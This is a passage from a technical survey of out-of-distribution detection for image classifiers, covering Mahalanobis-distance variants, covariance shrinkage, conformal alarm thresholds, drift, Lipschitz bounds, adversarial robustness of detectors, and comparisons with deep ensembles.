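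The covariance in the first example has a determinant of 4 × 0.25 = 1. A class twice as wide in both directions has variances of 16 and 1, so its determinant is 16. At a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 from each class, the density is a quarter as high in the wider class. The effect grows with the number of features. If one class has standard deviations 10% larger than another's in each of 640 directions, its log density is lower by 61 at the same Mahalanobis distance. Within a Gaussian class, the log density has a standard deviation of about 18, so typical members of the wider class would look more novel than nearly all members of the other.

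Summing the densities matters much less. If an input has weighted log densities of −300 and −310 for its two nearest classes, including the second raises the logarithm of the sum by only 0.00005. So in practice, the density score nearly equals the log density of the best-fitting class.

### Shared or separate covariances

A shared covariance can hide the shape of the individual classes. Suppose one class has variances of 4 and 0.25, as before, and an equally large second class has variances of 0.25 and 4. Their shared covariance has a variance of 2.125 in both directions. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2), measured from the first class's mean, then both have a squared distance of 1.88, whereas the first class's own covariance gives 1 and 16.

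Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two choices on their own networks and found that separate covariances detected novel images better, except for images of house numbers. The table shows the AUROCs. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of 200 kinds of objects, and ImageNet-O contains images outside the thousand ImageNet classes.

| Training data | Novel data | Shared covariance | One per class (DDU) |
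|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.829 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.825 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.689 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet (Wide ResNet-50) | ImageNet-O | 0.642 | 0.731 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-O | 0.617 | 0.713 |

The shared covariance gained at most 0.05 on house numbers but lost between 0.08 and 0.14 elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it did worse than the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.900 on the same kind of network. The shape of each class evidently matters most when novel images resemble the training data. It is less clear why the shared covariance does better on house numbers.

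Spectral normalization contributed less to DDU than the separate covariances did. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, removing the normalization lowered the density's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.961 against house numbers and from 0.913 to 0.909 against CIFAR-100.

### Too few examples per class

A covariance matrix for D features has D(D + 1)/2 separate entries, or about 205,000 for 640 features. An estimate from N_c examples has variance in at most N_c − 1 directions, because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. If N_c ≤ D, the estimated matrix has a determinant of zero and no inverse, so neither the Mahalanobis distance nor the density is defined.

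This happens on common benchmarks. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, fewer than the 640 features a Wide ResNet produces. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features a ResNet-50 produces. Fitting DDU to either dataset therefore requires some correction to the covariances.

Covariance estimates can be poor even when they have an inverse. Suppose the features are Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in each of 640 directions. Random matrix theory gives the approximate range of the estimated variances, and a related formula gives the average squared distance of new inputs of a familiar kind, relative to its true value.

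| Examples | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance | Inflation of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 4.5 | No inverse |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 2.8 times |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 1.8 | 1.15 times |
| 50,000 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 1.01 times |

With 1,000 examples, some directions appear 25 times less variable than they are, so harmless deviations along them count 25 times too much. This doesn't inflate the distances of the training examples, because the covariance was fitted to them. New images from familiar classes therefore appear further away than training images do.

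One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix:

Σ_c(ρ) = (1 − ρ) Σ_c + ρ v I

Here v is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.1 and v = 1, an estimated variance of 0.04 rises to 0.136, which reduces the exaggeration from 25 times to about 7. A variance of zero rises to 0.1, so the inverse always exists. But more shrinkage also reduces real differences between directions.

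The other common remedy is to pool the classes into a shared covariance, which on CIFAR-100 raises the number of examples available for each estimate from 500 to 50,000. It also saves memory, since with 2,048 features ImageNet's thousand separate matrices have 4.2 billion entries in total and a shared one has 4.2 million. A compromise is to shrink each class's covariance towards the pooled one.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that attempts to fit mixtures of Gaussians to pretrained ImageNet networks have so far failed. DDU's ImageNet results do not contradict this, because DDU trains its own networks with spectral normalization. For pretrained networks, most later work keeps the shared covariance and tries to correct its faults.

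### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined why the shared-covariance score works poorly on near-OOD inputs. The squared distance is a sum of terms l_j²/λ_j, one for each principal direction of the covariance, where l_j is the deviation in direction j and λ_j is the variance there. For a CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images differed clearly from familiar images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. Familiar and novel images had similar distances in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these directions that their terms outweighed the useful ones.

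Their remedy subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

relative d_c² = d_c² − d₀²

In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the class covariance and the overall covariance agree, so the two terms cancel. Up to an additive constant, the difference is −2 times the log of a likelihood ratio, which is the input's density under the class Gaussian divided by its density under the Gaussian fitted to all the data.

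Suppose two equally large classes have means of −3 and 3 in one direction, the same mean in 100 others, and a within-class variance of 1 in every direction. The overall variance in the first direction is 1 + 3² = 10. In that direction, a novel input at 0 has a squared distance of 9 from either class, and a familiar input at 3 has a squared distance of 0 from its own class. The other 100 directions add about 100 to each input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 14, so they can easily hide the difference of 9. These additions cancel in the relative distance, which is 9 − 0 = 9 for the novel input and 0 − 9/10 = −0.9 for the familiar one.

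Because of this cancellation, the relative distance cannot detect novelty in any direction that does not distinguish the training classes. If an input deviates by 20 in one of the other 100 directions, the plain squared distance and d₀² both rise by 400, so the relative distance does not change.

Ren and colleagues report that, for networks trained from scratch, the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, from 0.885 to 0.897 for the reverse pair, and from 0.531 to 0.690 for DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria. In the DNA task, the AUROC of the plain distance reached 0.662 early in training and then fell as the classifier became more accurate, while that of the relative distance rose.

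Large pretrained networks that were not fine-tuned on the task also gained between 0.032 and 0.165. After fine-tuning, the gains were mostly small or negative, with the DNA task as the main exception. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the correction lowered the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.944 to 0.931. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, so the correction has little left to remove.

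Müller and Hein's tests on ImageNet networks are consistent with a trade-off between detecting near and far inputs. The miss rate here is the share of novel images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. For one ResNet-50, the relative distance lowered the miss rate from 69.9% to 58.2% on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset whose creators removed images of ImageNet classes. But it raised the average miss rate over five datasets, including three far-OOD ones, from 49.5% to 62.5%. Across 44 networks, the five-dataset average barely changed, from 42.5% to 41.8%.

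### Normalizing the length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein trace many failures to the length of the feature vectors. If a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, its feature vectors would have nearly the same length, because random variations in so many directions average out. In SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet network with 1,024 features, lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Longer vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether or not the image was novel.

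A shared covariance explains part of the problem. Suppose one class has short feature vectors with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and an equally large class has long ones with a standard deviation of 3. The shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so members of the two classes have average squared distances of 0.2 and 1.8 per direction. A novel input that deviates from the first class's mean by 2 in every direction, twice that class's standard deviation, scores only 0.8 per direction and so looks less novel than a typical member of the second class.

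Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new input. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, this reduced the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. On SwinV2-B, the rate fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. One network, whose miss rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, accounts for more than one point of the 7.6-point average reduction.

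Normalization helped 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with a particular combination of data augmentation and regularization. The transformers' feature lengths already largely matched the Gaussian model's predictions, so there was little to correct, and their miss rates rose by two to three points.

Normalization also reduced errors on uniformly coloured and other very simple images. These often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors, so they are misclassified as familiar under the plain distance. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of synthetic image and counted a failure whenever the miss rate was at least 10%. SwinV2-B failed on ten kinds with the plain distance and on none after normalization.

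Dividing each feature vector by its length makes the detector miss any novelty that shows up only in the length. For ImageNet classifiers, length is a misleading signal, and removing it usually helps more than it hurts. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, take the improvement as a sign that the Mahalanobis distance had failed on ImageNet because of the raw features' geometry, not because the idea behind it was wrong.

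Another way to handle unequal classes is to give each its own distance threshold. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, did this for images of mouse liver because the distances differed greatly between healthy tissue and the known types of damage. Their complete system, which also includes a classifier for the known types, labelled only 0.16% of damaged tissue as healthy.

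### Adjusting the covariance for each input

A few atypical training examples can inflate the variance in some directions, which makes novel inputs there look ordinary. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, try to correct this separately for each new input. They normalize its feature vector f, take the part f_r that lies in the directions where the training data vary least, and replace Σ⁻¹ with

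(Σ − f_r f_rᵀ)⁻¹

They argue that reducing the variance along the input's own direction makes the distance more sensitive there.

The algebra does not support that explanation. Write r = f − μ_c for the deviation from the class mean and p = f_rᵀΣ⁻¹f_r. A standard identity gives the new squared distance as

rᵀΣ⁻¹r + (rᵀΣ⁻¹f_r)² / (1 − p)

The added term is positive only if p is below 1. Guo and colleagues report values of p far above 1, so the adjustment makes the distance smaller. Their argument that the squared distance stays positive relies on p being this large.

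For example, suppose one direction has a variance of 0.01, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a class mean of zero. An input that deviates from the class mean by 0.3 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second has a plain squared distance of 9 + 25 = 34. The adjustment changes the second variance to 0.0001 − 0.0025 = −0.0024, so the low-variance direction contributes −1.04 instead of 25, and the total falls to 9 − 1.04 = 7.96. This could still improve detection for much the same reason as the relative distance does, by removing directions that add mostly noise. It would also fit Guo and colleagues' observation that the adjusted scores are less spread out.

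The method raised the average AUROC across four ImageNet networks to 0.887, from 0.836 with the plain Mahalanobis distance. Almost all of the gain came from a ResNet-50, which improved from 0.684 to 0.874, while a vision transformer stayed at 0.943.

It is unclear how much the adjustment would add to Mahalanobis++, because the paper's ablation does not include Mahalanobis++ itself, which uses normalized features and within-class covariance without the adjustment. The ablation's baseline normalizes the features but apparently computes their covariance without separating the classes. On CIFAR-100, adding the adjustment alone to this baseline lowered AUROC from 0.895 to 0.881. Switching to within-class covariance, which Lee's method already used, then raised it to 0.922.

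### Using the distances to all classes

All the scores with a shared covariance so far use only the smallest distance in their final step. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that a familiar input is usually close to one class and far from all the others, whereas the distances of a novel input differ less. They start from Mahalanobis++ and subtract a multiple of the variance across classes:

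novelty score = min_c d_c² − α × variance of (d₁², …, d_C²)

Suppose a familiar input has squared distances of 4, 20, 20 and 20 from four classes, and a novel input has squared distances of 4, 8, 8 and 8. Mahalanobis++ gives both inputs a score of 4, the smallest squared distance. The variances of the squared distances are 48 and 3, so subtracting α = 0.05 times the variance changes the scores to 1.6 for the familiar input and 3.85 for the novel one.

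Kim and Yoon explain the pattern with neural collapse. In its ideal form, each class shrinks to a single point and the class means are equally far from one another. For centred features of length 1 and ordinary distances, the variance across classes is then

4R²s / (C − 1)

where R is the length of each class mean and s is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies in the space spanned by those means. An input halfway between two class means lies entirely in that space, as does one exactly at a class mean, so both have the same variance. In this ideal case, the extra term detects features that point out of the space of class means. It does not detect the absence of a clear nearest class, although that is the intuition behind the method.

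Compared with Mahalanobis++, MahaVar raised the average AUROC over three ImageNet networks from 0.878 to 0.886 and lowered the miss rate from 47.4% to 44.7%. Normalization had raised the AUROC much more on the same benchmark, from 0.802 to 0.878. MahaVar's AUROC gain was about 0.012 on two networks but only 0.003 on the third, a vision transformer. Kim and Yoon attribute the difference to the transformer's 768 features, since a thousand equally spaced class means need at least 999 dimensions.

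The weight α also has to be chosen, a problem Mahalanobis++ had avoided. Kim and Yoon choose it with a validation set of OOD images, and on a ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 0.928 to 0.893. A version that uses a ratio instead of a weighted difference removes α and did slightly better on the ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 0.884 compared with 0.882.

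## Alarm thresholds and deliberately misleading inputs

A novelty score only ranks inputs, so a detector also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Engineers seldom have examples of the novel inputs the detector will receive, so they decide what false-alarm rate to tolerate and set the threshold from familiar inputs alone. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the value that 95% of familiar inputs score below.

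### Why training data will not do

Training examples usually score lower than new inputs from the same source, because the network and the detector were both fitted to them. For example, a covariance matrix fitted to too few examples makes distances too large for new inputs from that source, but not for the training examples. A threshold based on training scores is therefore too low and causes too many false alarms. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, gives this reason for setting a Mahalanobis detector's threshold on separate images.

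*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) compared thresholds set on training data with thresholds set on held-out data in 96 settings with images, text and documents. The score was an input's distance to the nearest stored training features, and the target false alarm rate was 10%. Thresholds set on training data gave a rate of 19.4%, compared with 10.0% for those set on held-out data. Much of the gap is probably due to overfitting. Balachandran attributes it to drift between training and test data, but in benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 both sets come from the same source.

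### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value makes the threshold rule exact. With n held-out familiar inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x when p(x) is at most the chosen rate α. Suppose three of 99 held-out inputs score at least as high as x. Then p(x) = 4/100 = 0.04, and the detector flags x at α = 0.05.

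If x is familiar and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it lands in the top five with a probability of exactly 5%. This requires the new and held-out inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with independent draws from one source. The features need not be Gaussian, so the 5% rate holds even if the density fits badly. With n held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the detector can never raise an alarm at α = 0.05 if n is less than 19.

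The guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets one might have drawn, so the actual false-alarm rate with any one set can differ from the target. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the actual rate. For n held-out inputs and a target rate α, it is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With a target of 10% and 100 held-out inputs, the chance that the actual rate exceeds 15% is about 5.5%. With the same target and 1,600 inputs, the chance that it exceeds even 12% is below 1%. Lower targets need more data. With a target of 1% and 1,600 inputs, the chance that the actual rate exceeds 1.5% is still about 3%.

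Bates and colleagues also give a correction that makes the p-values valid at every threshold at once for at least a chosen share of possible held-out sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector catches fewer novel inputs.

The p-value formula uses only familiar data, so it doesn't limit how many novel inputs the detector misses. If the scores were random numbers, the p-values would still be valid, and the detector would flag 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of novel ones. The same happens if feature collapse gives novel inputs the same feature vectors as familiar ones. A detector might even flag fewer than 5% of uniformly coloured images, because they often have unusually small Mahalanobis distances. Estimating the miss rate requires examples of novel inputs, and the estimate applies only to inputs of that kind.

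### Most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare. For example, if 1 input in 100 is novel, then 10,000 inputs include 100 novel ones and 9,900 familiar ones. A detector that flags 95% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones would raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Correct alarms per 10,000 inputs | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
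|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |

AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common novel inputs are. If the scores for familiar and novel inputs are normally distributed with the same spread, the detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.99.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can also directly control the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values depend on one another because they all use the same held-out set, and such dependence can invalidate a statistical test. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, familiar inputs make up on average at most a fraction α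 of those the procedure flags.

This again reduces the number of novel inputs detected. With the normally distributed scores above, a very large held-out set and α = 0.1, the procedure would raise about 57 alarms in a batch of 10,000 inputs, and about 51 of them would be correct. It would avoid nearly all of the 495 false alarms but miss about half of the novel inputs.

### When the familiar data change

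The guarantee fails when familiar inputs stop resembling the held-out set. This can happen when a hospital replaces a scanner or a camera starts operating at night. Suppose familiar scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. If the average familiar score then rises by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 13%. With a rise of a full standard deviation, it becomes 26%. A fall in the scores is harder to notice because alarms become rarer and the detector misses more novel inputs.

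If the change affects only the mix of familiar inputs, one can reweight the held-out data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a p-value that gives more weight to held-out inputs typical of current conditions. If night photographs made up 10% of the held-out set but are now 30% of familiar inputs, each one counts three times and each daytime photograph counts 0.78 times. In a simulated example, correct weights restored control over the share of false alarms. Reweighting cannot help if the held-out set contains no night photographs.

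One can also monitor the p-values for drift. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a conformal martingale, the running wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the p-values are not uniform. Without drift the bets are fair, so the chance that the wealth ever exceeds 100 times the starting stake is at most 1%. A large value is therefore strong evidence of a change, but either drift or a run of novel inputs could cause it.

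Balachandran proves that this ambiguity has no general solution without labels. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs used to score above the threshold, and 14.5% of all inputs now do. The familiar data may have drifted, or 5% of the inputs may be novel and score like the most unusual familiar inputs, since 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%. Both cases produce identical unlabelled data, so no rule can adapt to the right one. If the data has drifted, keeping false alarms at 10% means flagging only 10/14.5, or 69%, of the high-scoring inputs. If 5% of the inputs are novel instead, the same rule catches at most 69% of them.

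Balachandran accepted this loss in designing a method that sets the threshold from recent unlabelled inputs, with an allowance for the estimated share of novel ones. In 1,695 tests with substantial drift and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the actual rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. The method typically caught about two-thirds as many novel inputs as a threshold set with labels.

Letting a detector learn from its own decisions can make it much worse. Some detectors store the inputs that look most novel and give later inputs a higher score if they resemble the stored ones. When no novel inputs arrive for a while, the detector stores unusual familiar inputs instead. This raises the scores of similar familiar inputs, so it stores more of them. Balachandran tested this on streams in which novel inputs were rare and arrived in bursts. More than 90% of the stored inputs ended up being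 familiar ones, and AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates, or 0.114 lower in a repeat with new random seeds. Checking candidates against a fixed held-out set before storing them prevented the collapse, but detection was no better than without updates.

### What a Lipschitz bound guarantees

The novel inputs discussed so far were accidental, but someone may also deliberately alter an input so that the detector accepts it as familiar. An upper Lipschitz bound on the feature extractor limits how far an alteration of a given size can move the input's features.

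Write the distance from an input x to a class centre e as d(x) = ‖W f(x) − e‖, where f is the feature extractor and W is a matrix, as in DUQ. Let L be the Lipschitz bound of f and ‖W‖ the spectral norm of W. If δ is a change to the input of length r, then

|d(x + δ) − d(x)| ≤ ‖W f(x + δ) − W f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ L r

The first step uses the triangle inequality, by which the distances from two points to the same centre cannot differ by more than the distance between the points. The second step uses the definition of the spectral norm, and the third uses the definition of the Lipschitz bound.

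If a novel input is at distance d from the centre, its distance stays above a threshold t under any change to the input shorter than (d − t)/(‖W‖L). With d = 10, t = 6 and ‖W‖L = 8, this limit is 0.5. With several classes, the condition must hold for every centre.

The Mahalanobis distance has the same form, with W = Σ^(−1/2), so ‖W‖ is one divided by the smallest standard deviation of the features in any direction. If the smallest variance is 0.0001, ‖W‖ is 100. Directions with very little variance make the distance sensitive to subtle novelty but also weaken the guarantee.

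### Why the bound is usually too loose

For a network without residual connections, the usual value for L is the product of the layers' spectral norms, a bound that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives from the rule for composed functions. This product can greatly exceed the true value, because the two are equal only if every layer stretches the same change by its maximum factor. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together the layers leave every distance unchanged.

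Tighter bounds exist but are hard to compute for large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product bound "overly conservative", partly because it does not account for the specific shape of units such as ReLUs. For deep ReLU networks with random weights, the gap between the upper and lower bounds proved in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) grows exponentially with the number of layers.

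Spectral normalization does not shrink the bound enough to make the guarantee useful at the settings used for images. If the trainable part of each residual block can stretch distances by a factor of 3, the skip connection raises the block's bound to 4, and ten blocks have a bound of 4¹⁰, or about a million. With ‖W‖ = 1 and a score 10 above the threshold, the guarantee covers changes of length up to 0.00001. The smallest possible change to an ordinary digital image, one brightness step in one colour of one pixel, has a length of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee does not cover any actual change to such an image.

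### Robustness tests

Published tests show that feature-distance detectors are often easy to fool, although a loose bound alone does not prove this. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with altered CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs. The alterations changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, which is practically invisible.

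| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the altered novel images generally scored as more familiar than real familiar ones. The relative distance resisted the alterations best, and combining several detectors also helped. But Fort used only 128 altered images and one kind of alteration, so a harder test might narrow the difference between the scores.

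Many other studies alter images to mislead the classifier and then test whether a detector detects them. This is an easier test because the alterations aren't designed to evade the detector. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, judged all 16 detectors they tested inadequate. Only the two based on the Mahalanobis distance detected some of the altered images. For one ImageNet network, the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from almost 1 to 0.49, depending on the kind of alteration. In a similar test on four ImageNet networks, Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, found that several strong detectors performed about the same as random guessing on at least one network, and that which detectors failed depended on the network.

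A detector can have a low AUROC in these studies and still be good at detecting novelty. A picture of a cat with invisible changes still shows a cat, so a detector of unfamiliar content might reasonably accept it. Successful detection is also weak evidence of security. Borji's Mahalanobis detector flagged every image in a set altered beyond human recognition, but failed when the alterations were designed to evade it.

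### Defences and certificates

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents a method that scores many noisy copies of an input and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. This helps because an alteration tuned to one exact image tends to lose its effect when noise is added. On deliberately altered inputs, the method beat earlier ones by up to 0.40 in AUROC. It has no proof of robustness, more noise worsens detection on unaltered images, and each copy needs its own run of the network.

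Certified methods prove that no change up to a stated size can defeat the detector on a particular input. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) obtain such proofs for any network, without retraining it, by adding noise to the input and then removing the noise with a separate model. They report that detection measures improved on earlier approaches by an average of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. This method, too, is slower than a single pass.

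Other methods build the certificate into training. Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take under any permitted change to the input, and training keeps these ranges narrow enough to be useful. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) uses this idea to prove upper limits on a classifier's confidence around novel images. The limits held even for kinds of novel image absent from training, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly fell. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) leaves the main classifier largely unchanged and adds a separate certified network that distinguishes familiar from novel inputs. Accuracy and detection on ordinary inputs again hardly fell. Both methods limit confidence rather than a feature distance, and both need examples of novel images for training.

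*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) provides the closest certified counterpart to a feature-distance score. Its networks cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and they learn to estimate how far an input lies from the boundary of the familiar data. The factor ‖W‖L is then 1 by design, so an input that scores 0.5 above the threshold stays flagged under any change of length less than 0.5. The certificate only limits how far a score can move, so it doesn't help detect a novel input that already scores below the threshold.

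## Comparison with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout measure how much predictions disagree and how uncertain each one is, whereas feature scores measure an input's distance from the training data. Either approach can flag a novel input that the other misses.

### Agreement far from the data

The difference is easiest to see on two moons, a toy problem with two interlocking crescents. The ensemble that van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on it was uncertain only along a diagonal line between the two classes and confident everywhere else, even far from any training point. DUQ was certain only near the crescents.

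The ensemble failed because its members learned nearly the same dividing line. Van Amersfoort and colleagues left out weight decay to encourage variety, but the problem is so simple that the networks still differed little. ReLU networks usually become highly confident far from the data, so the averaged prediction can be uncertain there only where members predict different classes, which seldom happens when their dividing lines are nearly the same.

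Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with an ensemble of ten deeper networks and with ten dropout passes. Their dropout test was weak, though, because the passes could hardly differ with only 1% of units switched off, or about one of the 128 in each layer.

This result need not carry over to images. A point in the plane has only two coordinates, and every good classifier uses them in much the same way. A photograph contains many more cues. One network might recognise trucks mainly by their wheels and another by their outline, so the two could give different predictions for a house number. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest that complex data let ensemble members differ more while still fitting the training set. This is a conjecture, but ensembling their CIFAR-10 network did raise the AUROC against house numbers (SVHN), from 0.906 for one network to 0.926 for three, 0.933 for five and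 0.942 for fifteen.

Distance has the opposite weakness, because it can flag a truck photographed in strange light as novel for its unusual features even though every member of an ensemble would correctly call it a truck. Liu and colleagues consider distance from the decision boundary and distance from the training data equally important. They recommend distance from the boundary for finding ambiguous inputs that come from the same source as the training data, and distance from the data where inputs are likely to change and mistakes are dangerous.

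### Total entropy and disagreement

Most published comparisons score an ensemble by its total entropy or its largest average probability, both of which respond to ambiguity as well as disagreement. Mukhoti and colleagues report total entropy and mutual information separately for five Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Total entropy did slightly better than mutual information against house numbers (0.977 versus 0.972) and CIFAR-100 (0.921 versus 0.913), but slightly worse against Tiny ImageNet (0.901 versus 0.909).

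Their explanation is that curated datasets contain few ambiguous images, so high total entropy usually does mean novelty. They tested the opposite case with active learning, which repeatedly adds labels for the highest-scoring inputs, using a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Mutual information and DDU's feature density both led to higher accuracy than the ensemble's total entropy, which also selects ambiguous digits. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits, while a single network using softmax entropy never got much above 50%.

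When the pool held only clear digits, reaching 90% accuracy took 155 labels with mutual information, 160 with DDU, 185 with total entropy and 245 with softmax entropy. Density and disagreement were therefore almost equally useful for choosing what to label.

Mukhoti and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.96 between an ensemble's mutual information and the negative log density on CIFAR-10. The figure comes from only three pairs of averages, one for each size of training set. It shows that both scores fall as the training set grows, but not that they are high for the same images.

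They also prove that disagreement between ensemble members can separate a novel input from an ambiguous one with the same total entropy only if at least one member's softmax entropy ranks the two the wrong way round. Total entropy is the sum of mutual information, which measures disagreement, and the members' average entropy. If the novel input has more mutual information, its average entropy must be lower, so at least one member has lower softmax entropy on the novel input than on the ambiguous one.

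### Results on small images

The table compares the single-pass methods with ensembles of five networks, using results from the papers that introduced the single-pass methods, published between 2020 and 2023. The ensembles' scores are total entropies.

| Method | Feature extractor | Training data | Novel data | Single-pass AUROC | Ensemble AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Three convolutional layers | FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.955 | 0.861 |
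| DUQ | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| DUE | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.967 |
| DDU | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| DDU | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| DDU | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| DDU | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| DDU | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.831 | 0.830 |

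DUQ had a large lead on FashionMNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble of only three networks matched it. On FashionMNIST, the ensemble barely improved on a single softmax network, which had an AUROC of 0.843. DUE's deficit of 0.009 is also small, since each of the two figures has a standard error of 0.005.

The only other large gap is DDU's lead of 0.08 over the ensemble on CIFAR-100 against house numbers. This gap depends on the architecture, since both methods reached 0.884 with another one, DenseNet-121. DDU also used a network with spectral normalization, while the ensemble consisted of ordinary networks. The softmax entropy of the normalized network had an AUROC of 0.854, so an ensemble of such networks might have closed much of the gap. However, Liu and colleagues found that adding spectral normalization to an ensemble did not help on this pair of datasets (AUROC 0.804 with it,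 0.812 without).

Results for the same method also vary between papers by more than most of these differences. The table below gives AUROCs for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers.

| Experiments by | SNGP | Ensemble | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.960 | 0.947 | 10 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues (DUE) | 0.940 | 0.967 | 5 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | 0.940 | 0.977 | 5 |

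SNGP beat the ensemble only in its developers' experiments. Each group's method beat the rival single-pass methods that the group tested on this pair. This may be because researchers know best how to tune their own methods, but the choice of score matters too. Liu and colleagues used the largest probability as the score in this comparison. When they switched to the Dempster–Shafer score, which depends on the size of the logits as well as their differences, SNGP's AUROC rose to 0.984.

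### Ensembles of SNGP networks

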